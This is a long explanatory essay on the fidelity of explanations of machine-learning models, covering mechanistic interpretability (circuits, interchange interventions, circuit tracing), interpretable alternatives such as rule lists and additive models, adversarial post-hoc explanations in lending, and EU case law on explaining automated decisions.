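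Describing the model's internal steps doesn't avoid Rudin's dilemma, because anyone who could read a complete account of them could use it in place of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines a faithful interpretation as a simplified causal model whose output stays close to the network's. It adds that, under this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Examining the internal steps may still answer Rudin's objection to surrogates that use the wrong features.

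### Circuits and interchange interventions

A network is a graph of neurons and connections, and a circuit is a part of this graph that contains at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. Researchers usually look for a small circuit that produces one behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which the circuit, run on its own, gives a different output from the whole network. The circuit's fidelity is one minus this error. A low error therefore shows only that the outputs agree on most inputs, even though the circuit comes from inside the network.

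An interchange intervention tests the steps by copying internal values from one run of the network into another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$, stores the result at a particular location, and then adds $z$. The test goes as follows:

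1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations, meaning the values of the neurons, at the chosen location.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite that location with the recorded activations.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Its stored sum becomes 4 + 5, so its output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Check whether the network also returns 12.

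A single success proves little. With these inputs, the network would also return 12 if the location held $x + z$ or $y + z$, because each number in the source is three higher than in the base. A different source separates the hypotheses:

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 13 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 16 |
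| $x$ only | 9 | 9 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. With single-digit numbers, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. If the agreement holds for all the algorithm's internal variables, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In larger cases, researchers sample pairs and report the share on which the network and the algorithm agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

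This kind of test can distinguish between models that always give the same outputs. One of the imaginary lenders uses a model that adds ten points for living in district A and subtracts them before deciding. Suppose a tester copies the running total from a district A applicant into the run for a district B applicant with the same default record. Because this applicant lives in district B, the model doesn't subtract the ten points, and her final score is ten points too high. In a model that checks only the default record, the same swap changes nothing.

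### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give one of the most complete accounts of a trained network's steps in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and return the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs early but took about 10,000 rounds of training to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

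Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats the numbers as positions on a circle, so that adding a number means rotating by an angle. The algorithm uses several frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number:

1. Convert the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. Combine them to get the position of the sum, using the standard identities for adding two angles, here $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$:

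$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is correct.
4. Add up the results for the different frequencies and return the $c$ with the highest total.

The network uses five main frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than the best wrong answer, 1 compared with 0.998. If all five have equal weight, the scores are 5 and about 2.6.

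The first evidence for this account was that activations throughout the network rise and fall periodically as the inputs change. Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights that turn the last layer of neurons into scores for the 113 answers. Almost all of the weights can be described with ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along each direction, the neurons' activity closely follows $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, which explains 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. Formulas with a single frequency also describe 433 of the 512 neurons well.

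Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
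| Replace the output scores with the fitted formula | 0.00000005 |

The network cannot do the task without the ten directions and does slightly better using only them, which is strong evidence that it gets its answers by adding on a circle. But an explanation that predicts the answers better than the network does not describe the network perfectly. The fitted formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and the network also computes the remaining 5 per cent. Fleisher could call the formula an idealisation, since it leaves out something that makes almost no difference to the answers.

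### Replacing the network with code

A programmer could replace this network with the readable formula, as Rudin's dilemma predicts. The formula needs only five frequencies and five weights, whereas the network has about 226,000 adjustable numbers. A program that uses the formula gives the correct answer for all 12,769 pairs, and the network does so for nearly all of them, so the two would rarely disagree, if ever.

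But Nanda and colleagues could have replaced the network without looking inside it, because they had chosen the task. They already knew that the instruction "add the numbers and take the remainder after division by 113" gives the same answers, and it is shorter than the account of the network's internal steps. The longer account is useful for describing how this particular network works. If nobody knew a network's function in advance, reverse engineering might be the way to discover code that could replace it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks.

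Knowing what task a model performs also doesn't reveal the steps it uses. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a finding that networks without attention, which transformers use to move information between positions in a text, can learn modular addition without the trigonometric identities. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) did find the identities in a network that adds numbers shown as images. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the language model Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts, such as the months, with ordinary base-10 addition rather than a circular method.

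### Replacement models for large language models

Language models are too large for anyone to fit a formula to each neuron by hand, and their neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The AI company Anthropic therefore built a "replacement model", which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. A transformer alternates between attention layers and layers of neurons called MLPs. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but replaces the MLPs with a new component called a cross-layer transcoder.

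The transcoder consists of millions of features, units that are meant to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "the word *digital*" or "say a sport". Only a small fraction of them are active at any point in a text. A feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $y^\ell$ is the output of the original MLP in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the transcoder's reconstruction of it, training minimises

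$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda\, P$$

where $P$ is a penalty that grows as features become more active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The objective has the same two parts as LIME's, one for error and one for complexity, so a compromise between accuracy and readability is built into the replacement model from the start.

For a language model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token (a word or part of a word). The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident, which probably made it harder than ordinary text. Even so, the replacement model is far from exact. Small errors in one layer alter the inputs to the next, so they accumulate.

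### What the error terms contain

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model that corrects these errors. They run the original model, measure how far each reconstruction is from the true MLP output, and add the difference back:

$$y^\ell = \hat{y}^\ell + e^\ell$$

They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the procedure as passing information to the transcoder but preserving the original MLP outputs.

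This exactness is not evidence that the features are right. If a transcoder returned zero everywhere, the match would still be perfect, because $e^\ell$ would equal the whole MLP output. The error terms contain whatever the features fail to capture, in a form nobody can interpret. They make the match exact in the same way that adding a list of disagreements to an inexact surrogate makes it exact.

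Ameisen and colleagues present the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The links show how strongly one node affects another. An error term has links leading out of it but none leading in, so the graph cannot show where it comes from. For a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised a request it should refuse.

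A complete graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues delete the least influential nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, they report how much of the explanation remains after these deletions. *Completeness* measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from error terms or deleted nodes.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
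|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study a 27-node graph in an afternoon, but it leaves out over 40% of what the measure counts. A 236-node graph still has gaps and is already hard to follow. Researchers often merge similar features by hand to make the graphs readable, which loses more detail.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different kind of gap in the explanation. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

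### Testing the graphs inside the original model

The replacement model may use different steps from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues check its graphs by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model returned 91. The experiment supports the separate pathways better than it supports the detailed explanation of how the model computes the last digit.

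More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the most effect, which makes it easier to confirm a graph.

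Making an explanation easier to read can make it less accurate about the model's steps. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to many layers, so one feature may stand in for a long chain of steps. A post on the forum LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, examines a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single steps that behaves the same way, and the usual penalty on active features can favour this replacement. The post reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had also noticed the risk. For a prompt about capital cities, a single-layer transcoder had features for Copenhagen and Denmark that activate each other in a chain, but the cross-layer version did not show this chain.

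### Many circuits in one network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score on these tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and test every circuit.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value follows from those of the neurons before it. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. Even when tested with interchange interventions, 159 mappings passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

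Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. No network had just one circuit interpretation.

Some of these explanations compete less than one would expect from the totals. A network may contain two circuits that can each do the task alone, just as an input can have several sufficient reasons for the same output. Both circuits are then real, and presenting either as the complete explanation would be a mistake. Other explanations multiply because they describe neurons as logic gates. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. Counting everything above 0 as "on" makes it an OR gate, whereas counting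 only 2 as "on" makes it an AND gate. It would be better to describe the neuron as adding its inputs, but the vocabulary of logic gates doesn't include that description.

The numbers also come from tiny networks with very few possible inputs, which leave a lot of room for coincidences. Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the earlier layers, so this is not a count for the whole network. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

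### When the mapping does the work

To run an interchange intervention, researchers need to know which activations correspond to a variable in the algorithm. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows researchers to transform the activations, swap the transformed values, and reverse the transformation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns the transformation by training. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method rotates the activations and looks for a variable along a few of the new directions. A rotation is linear, so it only mixes the neurons' values in fixed proportions.

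Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
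- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues use a weaker version of abstraction here, which considers only interventions that copy values produced by actual inputs. The result is plausible because the activations in each layer still identify the input. A sufficiently complicated transformation can recover the input, compute any variable the algorithm needs, and set the activations to whatever produces the required output. This means the transformation can carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to preserve enough information to identify the input.

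Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. They used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and a neural network as the transformation. Even with untrained models, whose weights were random, they achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. An untrained model follows no algorithm for the task, so a perfect score on this test cannot show by itself that a model uses the proposed steps.

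The theorem guarantees that a suitable transformation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. On a task that tested whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of three algorithms scored only about 50 per cent even with the complicated transformation, probably because it was not powerful enough. In the language task, the learned transformation failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not used in training. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false explanations, although the transformations did work on unseen examples of the familiar kind.

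An explanation of this type has two parts, the algorithm and the mapping that connects it to the network. Few people would call the explanation readable if the mapping is an eight-layer neural network, even if the algorithm has only two steps. Counting the mapping toward the explanation's complexity would rule out many of the trivial explanations, but it would also bring back the conflict between accuracy and simplicity.

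### Restricting the explanations, or accepting several

The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, and was nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained. A test that detects something the model has learned should behave this way. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think that a model represents the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, a failed test may only mean that the mapping was too simple.

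*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can mislead too, by combining causally unrelated features into a "parasite" that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In a test of grammar, a more flexible type of mapping found a pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether its verb was singular or plural. Finding a parasite doesn't prove that the genuine variable is absent, since the model may represent it non-linearly. The paper therefore recommends harder tests together with more flexible mappings when simple ones fail.

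A stricter definition can also require an explanation to specify where each variable is in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without settling where the variables are. *Constructive* abstraction requires each variable to have its own non-overlapping block of the network. But the 159 mappings in the XOR network also gave separate variables separate neurons, so this requirement alone does not guarantee a unique explanation.

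Méloux and colleagues suggest further requirements for explanations, such as justifying the omission of any part of the network. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different algorithm. They also consider accepting more than one explanation of the same network. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Engineers may need only an explanation that lets them predict and control a network.

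How much it matters that an explanation is unique depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model processes the applicant's district doesn't need a unique account of every step, as long as all the accounts that survive testing lead to the same answer about the district. If only some of them include the district, the regulator needs an intervention on the model that distinguishes between them. That requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have when they study an open model in place of a closed one, as Chlenski and colleagues did.

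## Who still needs the original model

Rudin assumes that anyone with an exact explanation can do without the black box. That depends on what the person wanted the black box for. A bank that uses it to make decisions can use the explanation instead. But an applicant the bank refuses never got to choose the model, and a scientist who trained a network to learn about a disease wants to understand the disease rather than the network.

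### Replacing the model with a readable one

The assumption holds for a developer who has an exact copy, such as a small tree that reproduces a random forest. But few black boxes have a known exact copy that people can read. A developer who wants a readable model will usually train one on the original data and compare its accuracy with the black box's.

COMPAS is Rudin's main example. She reports that on data from Broward County, COMPAS and the CORELS rule list have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, whereas the list needs only age, number of prior offences and, optionally, sex. A shorter form is also less likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing an error, compared with 3 per cent for a form with three. But the maker of COMPAS says most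 of its items do not affect the risk score, and if that is true, many of those errors would be harmless.

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i) \neq y_i\,] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(g)$$

where $g$ is a rule list, $n$ is the number of people in the training data, and $\text{size}(g)$ is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. For the Broward County data, CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute.

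The $y_i$ in this formula records whether person $i$ was arrested again, not how COMPAS scored them, so the list is an alternative to COMPAS rather than a surrogate for it. A court could switch to the list, but a defendant whom COMPAS had already rated as high risk could not learn the reason from it. CORELS learned from the same county's records, which may have given it an advantage over a score that experts designed for general use. Rudin cites two other studies in which interpretable and standard methods were about equally accurate for several definitions of reoffending.

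She has a theory about why accurate, readable models should often exist. Let $L(g)$ be a model's error and $L^*$ the error of the best model available, such as a set of boosted trees. The *Rashomon set* contains every model that is almost as good:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, g : L(g) \le L^* + \varepsilon \,\}$$

A finite data set often allows many models with similar accuracy. If these models are numerous and varied, Rudin argues, at least one of them is probably simple. As evidence that there are often many, she points out that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. Her argument is about what is likely, so it can't guarantee a simple model for any particular task. A simple model may also give some individuals different results from the original, even if both are equally accurate. Two yes-or-no models that are each 84 per cent accurate can give different answers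 for up to 32 per cent of people.

### How accurate interpretable models are

Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped her team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and one of them won a prize.

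That model was additive, meaning that it calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_p(x_p)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $g_j$ is a curve that a person can plot and inspect. A leading version of this model, the explainable boosting machine, learns the curves by gradient boosting, the technique used to build boosted trees (*Compositional Function Networks*, 2025).

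*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with several black boxes. On one version of the task, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, while two kinds of boosted trees, a neural network and TabICL (a large pre-trained model for tables of data) scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, and TabICL took about 19 minutes.

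The explainable boosting machine's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models but only 0.83 with those of the pre-trained models. A hospital could therefore replace TabICL with the explainable boosting machine and lose almost no accuracy, but the boosting machine's curves would be a poor guide to why TabICL rated a particular patient as high risk.

Readable models do worse on some other tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) compared six methods on seven data sets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and weights all classes equally. XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first on six. It beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by 0.015 on two data sets, 0.028 to 0.042 on three, 0.098 on one and 0.190 on the last. The XNNTab model, a neural network designed to be readable, scored within 0.02 of XGBoost on six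 data sets and 0.064 lower on the other.

XNNTab's developers ran this comparison themselves and classified their own network as fully interpretable, so an independent test would be more convincing. They left out an explainable boosting machine, which might have narrowed some of the gaps. Rudin complains that publishing habits in machine learning encourage researchers to choose favourable data sets and tune rival methods badly, which makes differences between algorithms look larger than they are.

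Additive models can perform worse when features matter in combination, as *Compositional Function Networks* points out. Suppose a transplant succeeds if the donor and recipient have the same tissue type, A or B, and fails otherwise. An additive model assigns points to each donor type and each recipient type, and predicts failure if the total is above some threshold. The totals for the two mismatched pairs add up to the same number as the totals for the two matched pairs, because both sums include all four point values once. If both mismatched pairs are above the threshold, at least one matched pair must be too, so the model will get at least one pair wrong. Adding a term for the combination of donor and recipient type solves this, but a model with many such terms is hard to read. Trees can represent combinations, but they become large and cumbersome when there are many features, according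 to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

So the developer of a model for tabular data has to try interpretable alternatives. Rudin's more modest policy proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Others could then judge whether the extra accuracy justified the loss of transparency.

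For images, Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those in training pictures of that species. The network adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer, so the explanation shows the last step of the computation. Networks of this kind have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. However, people can follow only the last step. The earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are as hard to understand as those of any other deep network.

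For language there is no comparable replacement to test, since Rudin herself says that nobody knows what an interpretable large language model would be.

### What the black box contributes to its replacement

Even when a developer can delete a black box, they may have needed it to build the replacement. Researchers derived the bird-recognition networks from ordinary deep networks by adding a layer of comparisons. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees trained without a network's help. Computing the exact tree for a random forest also requires having the forest first.

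Some black boxes are built to produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pre-trained network that takes in a data set and estimates all the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The additive model does not explain GAMformer, but users don't need to know how GAMformer arrived at the curves, because they can inspect the curves and test their predictions.

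A black box can also be used to find out how much accuracy is possible, as Rudin recommends. Her definition of the Rashomon set uses the accuracy of boosted trees as its standard. She also proposes banning black boxes when an interpretable model is equally accurate. This ban would require the same comparison, so someone would often have to build a black box to find out whether it is needed.

The developer may also have to keep the original model after replacing it. Someone who was refused last year because of the old model's output may still have the right to ask why, and the developer can't use the new model to explain that decision unless it is an exact copy.

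### Explanations from an opponent

An applicant refused a loan cannot replace the bank's model, however well she understands it. With an exact and readable copy, she could check whether the bank had applied its own model correctly, look for the easiest change that would get her the loan, and see whether her district affected the decision. An auditor could do the same for every applicant. The bank would no longer need the original if it had such a copy, but the copy would be no less useful to the applicant or the auditor.

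Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between cooperative and adversarial contexts. When a company develops a skin cancer detection system with the doctors who will use it, the context is cooperative because everyone wants the most helpful explanation. The context is adversarial when a bank refuses an applicant. The bank usually provides the explanation and knows the applicant may use it to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest.

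The bank can choose among explanation methods that give different results. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction of a boosted-tree model with 12 features. SHAP gave the first feature a large share of the credit, whereas DiCE gave the ninth feature the most. The bank can also choose among models. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed even in one of those cases. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same type of classifier trained on random labels.

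SHAP also compares each person with a reference group, which the bank can choose. For a linear score, SHAP's contribution for feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $x_j$ the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_j$ the group's average. Imagine a bank whose score is income minus twice the debt, both in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 10, which is too low for a loan.

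| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Average score | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0 |
| Applicants from her district | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | −20 |

Both rows correctly explain why she scored 20 points below average, so the bank can tell her either that her income was entirely responsible or that her debt was. Bordt and colleagues show a similar reversal in an artificial data set with two population groups.

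A dishonest bank could also exploit the fact that many explanation methods run the model on artificial records that no real applicant would have. The bank could apply a harmless rule to those records and a different rule to realistic ones. The explanation would then mostly describe the harmless rule, while the other rule decided real applications.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. This is right about feature scores, but some other statements about a decision are simply true or false. For example, anyone who can run the model can check the statement "You would have got the loan with an income 10,000 euros higher." But too many of these statements are true. On a German credit data set with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person. A bank whose model uses the applicant's district could give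 her one that mentions only income, and she would never find out about the district.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, defend post-hoc explanation methods. They argue that a simple explanation cannot be faithful to every aspect of a complicated model, so each method shows one aspect and neglects others. Someone may be able to fool SHAP or LIME, but not every method all the time. This is reassuring for an auditor who can apply several methods, but not for a loan applicant who gets one explanation that the bank selected.

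An exact explanation of the whole model would take away the bank's choice of which true statements to disclose, because the applicant or her adviser could derive all of them from it, including those about her district. It would also reveal a separate rule for artificial records, because it has to match the model on those records too.

Bordt and colleagues argue that auditors should ignore the bank's explanations. Even a basic check of whether an explanation fits the model requires running the model, and an auditor who can run the model can test it directly for discrimination. This is good advice about explanations like SHAP's, but an exact copy of the model would offer more. A finite number of tests can miss a rule that affects very few people, whereas an auditor could read that rule in the copy. But she can't take the bank's word that the copy is exact, so even if it is, she still needs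 access to the original model or a proof from someone she trusts who has that access.

### A formula is not enough

The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, called CK in court documents, had good reason to doubt the company's explanation. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated a very good credit standing. Yet the phone operator had refused her because of the company's assessment.

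A court in Vienna had to decide what information Dun & Bradstreet still had to give CK. The court's expert wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula behind her score, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

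In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company cannot meet its duty to explain a decision merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the decision in detail. The Court reasoned that neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible.

An exact explanation that the customer cannot follow therefore fails under EU law, as it does in Rudin's argument. The Court objected to complexity, so a company that makes decisions with a four-line rule list could perhaps satisfy the Court by giving the customer the list.

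Companies with complicated models have the same duty as others to describe the procedure and principles they "actually applied", in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data they used. The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union sets no minimum fidelity, but an explanation based on a surrogate would fail this test if it listed the wrong data, even if the surrogate's outputs always matched the model's. According to the court's press release, customers must also be able to understand how the company used the data, but the press release is not binding, and the corresponding sentence of the judgment mentions only which data were used.

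The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer this kind of contrastive explanation. Rudin objects that the most useful explanation of this kind describes the change that is easiest for the customer to make, and the company doesn't know which change that is. One person may find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job.

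The best choice also depends on what the customer wants to do. Freiesleben and König point out that age is useless in advice about getting a loan next time, because nobody can become younger. But if the customer wants to contest the decision as discriminatory, age may be what she needs to know about.

CK could not have discovered from the company's explanation alone that it was false, but she could compare it with the phone operator's refusal. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, including why this differed from the score it had sent her. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court that weighs the two sides' interests. The customer then gets an explanation she can understand, and someone independent can examine the material the company wants to keep from her.

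### What a scientist wants to know

Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics train networks to predict a phenomenon and then use post-hoc explanations of the networks to learn how the phenomenon works. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that this inference fails even when the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes the model perfectly. The scientist then knows how the model gets the right answers, but not whether nature produces the outcomes in the same way.

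For example, a network might predict storms from a barometer's reading and be right every day. A perfectly faithful explanation would be "the network predicts a storm when the reading falls sharply". This doesn't show that the falling needle causes storms, since pushing the needle down by hand would change the network's prediction but not the weather.

In Oh and Jin's terms, the model's reliability depends only on whether its predictions match the outcomes, and the explanation's faithfulness depends only on the model. Neither takes into account the phenomenon's structure, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, so improving either one can't supply the missing evidence. Describing the network's internal circuits would give more detail than listing important features, but only about the network.

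A reliabilist, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source, might reply that tracking outcomes is enough. Oh and Jin cite the philosopher Juan Durán for this view. They accept it for predictions and reject it only for claims about how the phenomenon works. For example, a sailor deciding whether to stay in port can rely on the network without knowing what causes storms.

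The reply is stronger if the model must be reliable in more situations. The network was right on every ordinary day, but it would have failed if somebody had tampered with the barometer. A model that also predicted correctly after every possible intervention would have to respond to air pressure, not to the needle. A faithful explanation of that model would correctly describe what would happen if the pressure changed, which is part of what Oh and Jin call structure. Their argument depends on testing reliability only on the population that scientists have validated the model against, which usually consists of observations, not interventions.

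Even this much stronger reliability would not reveal the mechanism. A model could predict the effect of every change in pressure without representing how air and moisture produce a storm, just as two programs can reach the same sum by different steps. So Oh and Jin are right about mechanisms, while the reliabilist is right about predictions and, if the tests include interventions, about what depends on what. Collecting evidence from interventions means experimenting on the phenomenon itself, which Oh and Jin say the scientist has to do anyway.

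They do not reject scientific uses of post-hoc explanation. An explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but it cannot establish how it does work. The suggestion deserves attention only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested. The researchers who explained a network's diagnoses of diabetes tested their suggestion by measuring the pancreatic tissue.

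Oh and Jin's point applies equally to interpretable models. Rudin notes that models of reoffending based on age and criminal history are purely predictive, and that a feature's importance in them does not reflect its causal effect. Replacing a black box with a rule list removes any doubt about whether the explanation fits the model, but the list may still be as poor a guide to causes as the barometer. Once experiments have confirmed a hypothesis, then, a scientist no longer needs the original model or an exact copy of it.

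### How much fidelity each use needs

Developers, auditors, applicants and scientists need an explanation to be right about different things and on different inputs.

| Use | What the explanation must get right | Inputs that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model without changing decisions | Every output | Everything the system may receive |
| Finding faults in the model | Leads that a developer can check | Ordinary and unusual inputs |
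| Auditing for discrimination | The effect of the protected feature | Realistic records, with and without the feature changed |
| Getting a loan next time | A change that would reverse the refusal | The applicant's record, with changes she can make |
| Contesting a refusal | Which data affected the decision | The applicant's record, including changes she cannot make |
| Suggesting a scientific hypothesis | Patterns that the model relies on | Data like those the scientist has observed |

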